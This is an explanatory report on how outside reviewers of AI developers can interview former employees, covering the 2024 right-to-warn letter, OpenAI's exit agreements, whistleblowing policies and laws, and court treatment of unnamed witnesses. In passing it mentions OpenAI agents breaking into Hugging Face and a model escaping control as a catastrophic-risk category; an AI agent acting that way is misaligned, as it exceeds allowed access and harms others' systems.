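4. It will not retaliate against staff, past or present, for making confidential information about risks public once other processes have failed.

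The fourth principle goes furthest, but it is conditional. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once there is an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

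### When a channel exists but may not work

Suppose a researcher leaves a developer believing that it released a model after a safeguard had failed a test. The company has an anonymous hotline, but she never used it because two colleagues had and nothing changed. May she publish the test result under the letter's fourth principle?

If the hotline leads only to the company's own compliance staff, she may go public, whatever she thinks of the hotline, because an adequate process must also reach regulators and an independent organisation. She should still publish no more than she needs to, which might mean reporting the failure but not the technique that defeated the safeguard.

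The case is harder if the hotline does reach all three. She should then have tried it first, unless her colleagues' experience shows that the process isn't "adequate". The letter does not define that word or specify who decides whether a process is adequate. If the researcher decides, anyone who distrusts the company can skip the process, but if the company decides, it can defeat the exception with a hotline that nobody answers. It's also unclear when a process has "failed", because a company might investigate properly and still disagree with her.

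Her distrust would not be unusual. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, surveyed some of them anonymously. *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to get whistleblowing policies published, quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is less alarming than it looks because, by AIWI's own account, about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also reported internally first, and an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

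The EU rules that OpenAI (2026) summarises in an appendix to its Raising Concerns Policy are more precise. They may protect someone who goes public after reporting to the company or an authority and getting no appropriate action in time. The same applies to someone who reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The researcher's belief that the hotline is useless would not be enough by itself, because she could have gone straight to an authority.

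For a reviewer who interviews her, the more useful question is whether she or her colleagues reported the problem at the time. It also helps to see the report and the reply, because a dated report would show what they believed while they still worked there. The reviewer does not have to decide whether she was entitled to publish.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". Verma and Tiku report that Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply. OpenAI had already said it would not enforce its exit agreements against former employees.

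Some of what the signatories wanted was already under way. OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, two months before the letter. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer connects that decision with the public dispute over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which had been in the news again in July.

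Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That description may be too generous, since Anthropic also published its framework for complying with California's AI law that month. AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July. The 2024 letter may have contributed to these changes, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the leaked documents, the campaign and the new law.

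### What exists in late 2026

Anthropic has come closest to the first commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause Anthropic does offer must not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Anthropic's commitment does not mention vested equity, so it meets only half of the signatories' request. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, but its main text includes no promise about non-disparagement clauses.

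Both companies have anonymous channels, though neither fully matches the second commitment. At OpenAI, the Compliance team runs the Integrity Line and can escalate a safety concern to senior leadership or to a committee of the board. The company says it cannot access the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but it has not described how an outsider could verify this. Staff may also go to regulators or Congress without telling the company first. The Integrity Line does not reach an independent organisation, and the policy does not cover former employees outside the EU.

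OpenAI's policy also limits what staff can expect when they report a safety concern. The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks the right people made a dangerous choice might therefore get an accurate reply that doesn't address the danger.

At Anthropic, staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy or to another executive who doesn't report to that person. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. If a report concerns the responsible executive, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general safety suggestions, but its transparency page describes only the channel for policy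 breaches as anonymous. Because that channel is for breaches, it doesn't cover an employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's January revision the most comprehensive policy of its kind among frontier developers. By AIWI's count, the revision wholly or partly addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations on the 2024 version. The policy still offers no appeal and does not establish how independent the Compliance team is, which matters most to someone accusing senior managers. It is also unclear whether staff could enforce its promises in court where the law doesn't already protect them.

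The third commitment, a culture of open criticism, is harder to check from documents. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. One part covered risk culture, which includes leadership, awareness of risk and whether staff feel able to speak up. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on this part. Anthropic got 50%, behind only the chipmaker Nvidia at 75%. The scores rate what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not reflect practice. A company may also score lower than it deserves if it keeps its rules on raising concerns in a separate policy.

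OpenAI's policy allows much less outside criticism than the signatories wanted. It encourages internal debate and protects reports to authorities, but it lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. The policy would not protect an employee in California who showed a worrying test result to an independent safety group.

No published policy at OpenAI or Anthropic grants the fourth commitment. OpenAI states that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. Anthropic's promise covers criticism but does not change confidentiality agreements. The law may protect some of these disclosures even without the company's consent.

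Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess. AIWI listed it as having disclosed only minimal information about its whistleblowing system, and reported in January 2026 that the company still had not published its policy. The system may be good or bad, but a reviewer would have to ask the company for the policy. On risk governance as a whole, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's framework 12%, compared with 35% for OpenAI's and 49% for Anthropic's.

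### Serving employees and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a very different letter. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

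akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on GitHub that day, lists 1,134 signatories. Anthropic supplied 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). About three quarters of those on the first day's list gave their names, whereas only one of the five serving employees who signed the 2024 letter had done so.

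The 2024 letter was much riskier to sign than the 2026 one, because it asked the signatories' own employers to give up legal power over critics. The 2026 letter asked a government for help, and the signatories' managers signed it too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI engineers who signed were agreeing with both their company and its chief executive. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

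Seventy of the signatories added public comments. Most discuss the race between companies or countries, and only a few mention practices inside a company. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", but gave no example. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". The comments show that current employees at several companies will publicly describe their own industry as dangerous. This supports former employees who make the same judgement, but it doesn't help much with a claim about a particular launch.

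Current employees do sometimes put pressure on their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed another open letter, which urged their employers to resist military demands for looser limits on AI. Evan Hubinger's public reply to Jacob Coxon is another example. But these are statements about policy and strategy. A current employee who reported a skipped test would reveal confidential information and might be one of three people who could have known about it, so having many co-signatories would not protect them.

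Nanda, Saunders and Ziegler signed both the 2024 letter and the July letter. Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, so their public criticism did not shut them out of the industry. Coxon also signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, and David Robinson signed it as an OpenAI employee. By early October both had left and published their criticisms.

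## Establishing what a former employee is free to say

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson could publish harsh opinions of OpenAI without disclosing any test results, but a reviewer usually wants those results. Whether a former employee may share them depends on what she signed when she joined, anything she signed when she left, and which laws protect her in disclosing that information to that recipient. No general description of these rules can replace advice from a lawyer who has read her contracts.

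### Obligations that outlast the job

The confidentiality agreement is the first thing to check because it is usually the broadest restriction and often has no end date. It can cover test scores, internal messages and plans for unreleased models, but not what the company has already published, and it normally leaves people free to give opinions. Some agreements define confidential information broadly enough to include the date of a meeting, so even a yes-or-no answer could be a breach.

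A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including criticism based entirely on public facts. Suppose a developer publishes that it tested a model for six days. A former employee bound by the clause could repeat the figure but couldn't add that six days was too short. She could still say that six days was plenty, so a reviewer may hear only her favourable opinions. Some clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise her.

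Either obligation may reappear in a separation agreement, which a company offers to a departing employee, usually with severance pay in return for signing. The agreement often includes a promise not to sue. Not everyone signs one, so a reviewer should ask whether the former employee did, when, and what she received for it.

Even where no contract term forbids a statement, a company that can cancel a former employee's vested equity can make the statement very expensive for her. The power to stop her selling her shares has a similar effect. Shares in a private company have no open market, so she may depend on occasional sales that the company organises. If it excludes her from those, she may be unable to turn valuable shares into cash.

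Trade-secret law applies whether or not a former employee signed anything. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to guard. A method for training a model would normally qualify. The fact that a manager cancelled a safety test is much less likely to qualify, though a company might still argue that it does. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover telling a private reviewer, and a reviewer who knowingly accepts a trade secret from someone with a duty to protect it may also be liable.

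Finally, some legal restrictions apply even if the developer agrees to disclosure. Classified information stays classified, and US export rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Few questions about safety practice need such material, so a reviewer can usually ask the former employee to leave it out.

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

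OpenAI's exit paperwork combined several of these obligations. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

The terms became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, reported them in Vox. Davies (2024) quotes Piper's finding that people who didn't sign could "lose all vested equity they earned during their time at the company". According to the extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred signatories from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. A reviewer who asked a signatory that spring whether she was free to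 speak therefore could not have relied on the answer.

Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He also wrote that the provision should never have been in OpenAI's documents and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Hasnain, a blogger, quotes Kwon's message from Vox's second report, published on 22 May.

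The second report drew on leaked documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release in order to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, according to the copy of Piper's reporting at North County Cruisers. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company for staff equity. Vox reported that these documents gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or block them from selling it.

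People still dispute what Altman knew. Executives sign long documents without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he had noticed this one. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement, in a declaration filed with the former employees' court brief of April 2025. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. For a reviewer, it matters more that the threat to equity was in writing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but that doesn't show how many people the threat kept quiet.

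On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and that Kwon had apologised for the distress. The release did not cover mutual clauses. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes how Altman and other executives had answered staff questions about it the day before.

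OpenAI later described the release more generously. In August, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). But at about the same time, Kwon told five senators that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements except in specific cases, NDTV reported. The company's May statement, which Quartz reproduces, also kept the exception for mutual clauses.

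A former employee with a mutual non-disparagement clause may still have to comply with it. Such people are probably senior, since a company is more likely to make promises in return to someone with bargaining power. Senior people also often know the most about how a launch decision was reached. A reviewer should ask to see the letter each person received in May 2024. The letter dealt with equity and criticism but did not change confidentiality agreements. Someone it released could say that Superalignment had too little computing power, but might not be free to say how much it had.

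### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had already filed a formal complaint, wrote to the chair of the SEC to ask for an investigation of OpenAI's agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule can apply to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

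The allegations against OpenAI were similar. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, the letter alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and could not accept government money for whistleblowing. Losing that money matters because, as Beri notes, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanction their tip leads to. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme. Kohn was the complainants' lawyer, so this was an advocate's opinion.

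OpenAI replied in July that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Bourgeois added that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. The more serious allegation was that a clause required consent before speaking to a regulator, and removing a ban on criticism would not by itself fix that.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. A full answer would have shown whether the company used the consent requirement in practice. The SEC would not say whether it had received a submission, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). No enforcement order appears to have followed, so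 the claim that OpenAI broke the rule remains an allegation.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, commits the company not to prohibit anyone from making lawful disclosures to the authorities or giving them documents. A former employee who left before then should check whether her agreement contains the older terms and whether OpenAI has withdrawn them in writing.

### What is known of the terms in late 2026

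The whistleblowing policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published give some idea of the risks, although they are not the contracts that former employees signed. OpenAI's current policy classes taking company documents outside its IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". A former employee who offers a reviewer an internal file could create a legal problem for both of them, and the reviewer should not open it before getting legal advice.

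OpenAI's control over share sales is harder to establish. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *Is OpenAI OK?* that, as of 16 July 2025, the company could still forbid former employees to sell vested equity and had not disavowed that power. Gwern also wrote that OpenAI had refused to promise not to confiscate equity, but the letter of May 2024 contradicts this. It would be safer to read the former employee's current share agreement than to rely on the essay.

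Anthropic lets people disclose that a non-disparagement clause exists, so a former employee should be able to tell a reviewer whether she signed one. OpenAI's old agreement forbade this disclosure. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI.

The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when the group campaigned for publication. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which contains such protections.

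### Which disclosures the law protects

Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who makes it, what it reports and who receives it. The table summarizes the rules most likely to matter. None of them ordinarily protects a disclosure to a private reviewer, such as METR or an accounting firm.

| Rules | Status | Former employees | Subjects | Private reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not mentioned, so uncertain | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | No |
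| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Yes, under the state's general whistleblower law | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | Depends on the final text | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers, including to national security | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force | Yes | Possible breaches of securities law | No |
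| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to AI Act breaches from August 2026 | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Only if public disclosure is lawful |

SB 53 is the law most relevant to a reviewer's work. The text at FindLaw forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain matters to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this definition could cover a large share of a developer's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, lost their protection while the bill was going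 through the legislature.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the danger must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. But all employees, covered or not, can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. According to LawAI, these include a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework and materially misleading statements about it. Outside reviewers examine the same matters, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false may be protected if she tells the Attorney General but not if she tells METR.

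The law is less clear about people who have already left. An employee dismissed for making a report has an obvious claim, but someone who first speaks six months after leaving would have to argue that she still counts as an employee, or that the ban on enforcing restrictive contracts protects her too. The remedies are also uncertain. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to get damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

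Federal action could also weaken SB 53. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) covers a presidential order directed against state AI laws, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would go further, barring states for three years from enforcing laws on the development of AI models. A reviewer should check whether Congress has passed such a law before telling anyone that California law protects them.

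New York protects more people, because section 740 of its Labor Law covers former employees and some contractors. People there rely on section 740 because the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section. Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or public body about lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, section 740 will also protect reports of breaches of that act.

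The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an OpenAI employee had seen the danger of the attack on Hugging Face beforehand and warned the government, it's unclear whether current law would have protected her. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws, but the example is sound. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it. The first thing to check in a final version is whether "employee" includes people who have left.

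The EU directive expressly covers former employees. From 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the AI Act, it applies to reports of breaches of that act. Someone who follows the directive's rules isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive protects reports inside the company and to public authorities, and it protects going public under the narrower conditions described earlier. OpenAI gives disclosure to civil society organisations as an example of going public, so disclosure to a nonprofit reviewer might be protected under those conditions, though a confidential interview doesn't fit easily into that category.

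Which whistleblowing rules apply also depends on where the person worked. A researcher who worked only in San Francisco would struggle to use the EU rules, and one who worked for Google DeepMind in London would look to the UK's whistleblowing law.

### Arranging the interview

The reviewer's first message should explain who the reviewer is, what the review covers and who will see the former employee's answers. It should not ask about safety practice, because an eager former employee may answer immediately and breach her agreement before anyone has read it. The message should also suggest that she speak to her own lawyer first, since the reviewer's lawyer works for the reviewer and can't advise her. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential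 information.

Next, the reviewer should ask the former employee for her signed agreements: the employment contract, the confidentiality agreement, any separation agreement, the equity terms and any later letter that changed them. As the OpenAI case shows, sharing an agreement may be a breach. If so, her lawyer can read the documents and tell the reviewer which topics she is free to discuss. People who have lost their copies can ask the company for new ones. In California, former employees may also request personnel records about their performance or any grievance, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis. A dated grievance could show that she raised the problem while she still worked there.

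With her consent, the reviewer can then ask the developer for a written release. Consent is essential because a request that names her tells her old employer that she is talking. If she doesn't want that, the reviewer could ask for a release covering everyone who worked on a particular launch. The release should name the reviewer, the subject and the period, and it should deal with equity as well as confidentiality. For example:

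> The company will not treat anything that [name] tells [reviewer] about the safety testing of [model] between [dates] as a breach of any agreement with the company. It will not cancel her equity, or restrict her from selling it, because of what she says. This release does not cover model weights, training methods or unfixed security vulnerabilities.

Her lawyer may want changes, particularly to the exclusions, which a company could draft so broadly that she could say nothing useful. A release that ends only the non-disparagement clause would let her criticise the testing but not describe it.

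A developer may have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding having to make the same offer to hundreds of people. The reviewer should record the request, the answer and any reason given, but shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that the company has something to hide. It would be more telling if the company released two former employees who admired its safety work but refused to release a third who had worked on the same launch and criticised that work.

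Even without a release, a reviewer can ask a former employee questions that she can answer without disclosing confidential information. She can usually give her job title and dates of employment, explain a published method, or say which public reports she contributed to. She may also be able to suggest what records a reviewer should request from any developer that runs safety tests. But answering "Did the biology tests finish before launch?" would disclose a non-public fact, even if the answer were just "no". If she can't answer, the reviewer can ask the developer, which is free to reply.

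### Interpreting vague answers and silence

William Saunders gave no reason for leaving OpenAI in February 2024, months before he took his concerns to the Senate. It would have been wrong to conclude in March that he had no concerns. His case doesn't show why he held back. He may have been under an obligation to stay silent, or he may have preferred to wait.

Delay is common in other industries too. In the 30 whistleblowing cases that Beri studied, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with over 80% of the last reports. People who end up speaking to outsiders have often tried colleagues or managers first.

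Reviewers can look at which topics a former employee describes in detail and which she leaves vague. If she describes public tests precisely but is vague about every internal one, she is probably following a confidentiality agreement. If she praises the company in detail but refuses to discuss any weakness, a non-disparagement clause could be the reason, although she may simply have liked working there. If she speaks freely about other internal matters but can give no date, document or name for her main allegation, she may not know much about it. A confidentiality agreement doesn't explain this well unless her lawyer has cleared only some topics.

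In the remaining cases, a former employee holds back by choice. She may want to protect a friend who still works at the developer, avoid a dispute with a future employer, or keep quiet about her own part in what happened. Beri found that 20–33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported, and a former employee who helped write a misleading safety report might well be cautious about discussing it.

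When a former employee doesn't answer a question, the simplest approach is to ask her why, while making clear that she needn't say. The reviewer can offer neutral choices: "I can't discuss that", "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say". The record should keep her reply separate from the reviewer's interpretation.

| Reason for the gap | Example of an accurate record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "Declined to give the test date, citing her confidentiality agreement. Reviewer has not seen the agreement." | Ask her lawyer about the wording, or ask the developer for the date |
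| No knowledge | "Did not know when the tests ended. Worked on another team that month." | Find someone who was on the testing team |
| Discretion | "Free to answer, according to her lawyer, but did not want to identify a colleague." | Ask about the event without the name |
| Unknown | "Declined and gave no reason." | Ask again if her obligations change |

Even when an entry in the first row is well supported, a reviewer cannot infer from it what she would have disclosed. Her confidentiality agreement covers the date the tests finished, whether that was a month before the launch or a week after it, so her refusal gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either answer. A pained expression or a long pause is not reliable evidence either, though some reviewers will be tempted to read it as a hint. A former employee could hint whether or not the facts supported her, and the developer would have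 no specific claim to answer.

People in the last row are worth asking again later. A developer may issue a release, a new law may come into force, or a former employee may sell her shares and feel able to say more. The reviewer should date each refusal and keep the exact question to match it with any later answer.

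## Establishing what the person was in a position to know, and when

A former employee who is free to talk may still describe something she never saw or a practice that ended years ago. The reviewer therefore needs to establish the period when she had direct access to what she describes, which is often shorter than her time at the company. This period can also differ by subject. Someone who ran biology tests for two years may have attended launch meetings for only the last four months.

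### Drawing the window

The period a former employee knows first-hand starts when she takes up the relevant role and ends when she changes teams, loses access or leaves, whichever comes first. The date she lost access is the easiest to overlook. A company may cut off her accounts on the day she resigns but keep her on the payroll for another month, or a reorganisation may remove her from the mailing list for test results. A reviewer can ask, "When did you last open a test report yourself?"

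Even someone in the right job may have had limited access. Anthropic (2026) lists plans under October 2024 that include several clearance levels for staff, separate permissions for each role and barriers between different kinds of sensitive material. These sensible precautions against theft also mean that a researcher may know little about what a colleague at the next desk is working on.

Suppose a review covers the 36 months from January 2024 to December 2026. The witness joined the developer's safety team in 2022, moved to a product team at the end of June 2024 and left the company at the end of October.

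| Period | Months | Share of review | Her knowledge of safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 6 | 17% | First-hand |
| July to October 2024 | 4 | 11% | Second-hand, from colleagues and internal documents |
| November 2024 to December 2026 | 26 | 72% | None, apart from what friends tell her |

Her earlier work may help her explain how the company operated, but it falls outside the review period. She has first-hand knowledge of 6 of that period's 36 months.

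This percentage doesn't measure how believable she is. If she says that the tests for a May 2024 launch were unfinished, she may be an excellent witness because she worked there throughout, but she is hardly a witness to a launch in 2026. Counting months can also understate how much she saw. If the developer released five models in the three years, two of them before July 2024, she was there for 40% of the launches.

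Former employees often describe their old workplace in the present tense. If one of them says "They never finish the tests", the reviewer should ask which launches she means and record the claim with their dates.

### How US courts treat unnamed former employees

American judges face a similar problem when investors accuse a company of fraud and rely on unnamed insiders. A 1995 law requires the investors to set out detailed facts in their complaint, before they can demand documents from the company, so their lawyers look for former employees. The facts must support a strong inference that executives deceived investors knowingly or recklessly, and the Supreme Court said in 2007 that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

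In *Novak v. Kasaks*, investors alleged that the clothing retailer AnnTaylor had concealed how much of its stock was unsaleable. The trial judge objected that they had not named the former employees they relied on. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2000 that investors need not name a source if other facts, such as documents, adequately support the allegation, or if they describe the source well enough to make it probable that someone in that position would have the information. The court was concerned that requiring names could deter informants or expose them to retaliation.

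Judge Jay Bybee applied this test to six unnamed sources in *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp* (2009). Digimarc, which made secure identity documents, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 million, and the investors wanted to show that executives had done so deliberately. Their claim covered April 2003 to July 2004, but two of the sources had left before then. One was a human resources manager who worked there until 2002, and the other was a financial controller who worked there from December 2001 to mid-2002. The controller may well have understood the accounts in 2002, but could only repeat what unnamed finance staff had said in 2003, without dates or specifics.

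Bybee treated hearsay as a sign that a report might be unreliable, especially when the source couldn't say which projects or employees it concerned, but he did not reject it automatically. One source, an IT worker, did have first-hand knowledge, because a manager had told them to reprogram the timesheet software so that supervisors no longer had to approve staff hours. The court found this account specific enough but thought the change might have an innocent explanation. The Ninth Circuit, Bybee's court, was still testing former employees' personal knowledge in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit rejects securities claims, viewing confidential witness allegations with skepticism*.

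Judge Frank Easterbrook (2007), in *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc*, was more sceptical of unnamed sources. Managers at Baxter's Brazilian subsidiary had invented sales, and investors suing the company relied on three former employees and two consultants to show that headquarters knew. The investors' lawyers said they would never reveal the sources' names. Easterbrook wrote that the sources might have ulterior motives, be lying or not exist, so judges must discount what they say, usually steeply. He accepted that unnamed sources could sometimes corroborate other evidence.

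The dates were also a problem for the investors. One source claimed to have told Baxter's finance chief about the fraud in the first half of May 2004. Even if that was true, it couldn't show that executives knew about it when they filed the annual report in March.

In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs Incorporated*, Judge Richard Posner (2008) accepted allegations from 26 unnamed sources because their jobs had put them in a position to know the facts at first hand, they gave convincing detail, and several of them confirmed some of it. A law professor had complained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2007) that judges on the same appeals court had used the Supreme Court's ruling to "eliminate the use of confidential witnesses", but Posner's decision showed that the court had not gone that far.

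In *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company* (Posner, 2013), investors alleged that Boeing executives had promised a first flight of the 787 Dreamliner in June 2009 while knowing that its wings had failed stress tests. Their complaint described its source as a senior Boeing engineer with direct access to the test files, and the trial judge let the case continue on that basis. Boeing then discovered that he had never been its employee. He had worked for a contractor, and he testified that his work was on a later version of the aircraft and that he was not doing work for Boeing when the tests took place. His team leader said that only people with a job-related need could see the results.

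The investors' lawyers had relied on an investigator's notes. None of them spoke to the engineer until six months after filing that complaint, and nobody had shown it to him. The investigator had doubts because the managers he named did not match what she could learn about Boeing's reporting lines. The trial judge never determined whether he had changed his story or the investigator had misreported it. Either way, the investors had lost their only inside source, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case.

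A reviewer can ask the courts' questions about position, dates, detail and corroboration. The Boeing case also suggests confirming the former employee's job and dates, speaking to her directly, and showing her the written version of her claims before relying on it. "Worked at the company" is too vague if she worked for a contractor or on a different model.

The courts' verdicts are less useful to a reviewer, because the judges were deciding whether a lawsuit could go ahead, and these cases depended on whether executives intended to deceive. A reviewer usually wants to know whether something happened. The IT worker's story failed as proof of fraud, but a reviewer would want to know that managers had removed an approval step, whatever their motives. A reviewer can also follow up hearsay and request logs without starting a lawsuit.

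Easterbrook's steep discount depended on nobody being able to check the sources' stories. A reviewer who knows a former employee's identity and has checked her role can keep her name out of the report without discounting her account so heavily. Readers can't make those checks, so they need as precise a description of her job and dates as her safety allows.

### Knowledge that ages quickly or slowly

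Knowledge of test procedures and software tools goes out of date quickly because developers need harder tests and new tools as models improve. Someone who left in 2024 may describe a biology test accurately but know nothing useful about the one the company runs in late 2026.

Staffing changes quickly too. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, assigned testing and monitoring to the Preparedness team, which was expected to coordinate with Superalignment, among others. Superalignment lost both its leaders five months later. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. A researcher who left in 2024 can't say from experience which account is correct.

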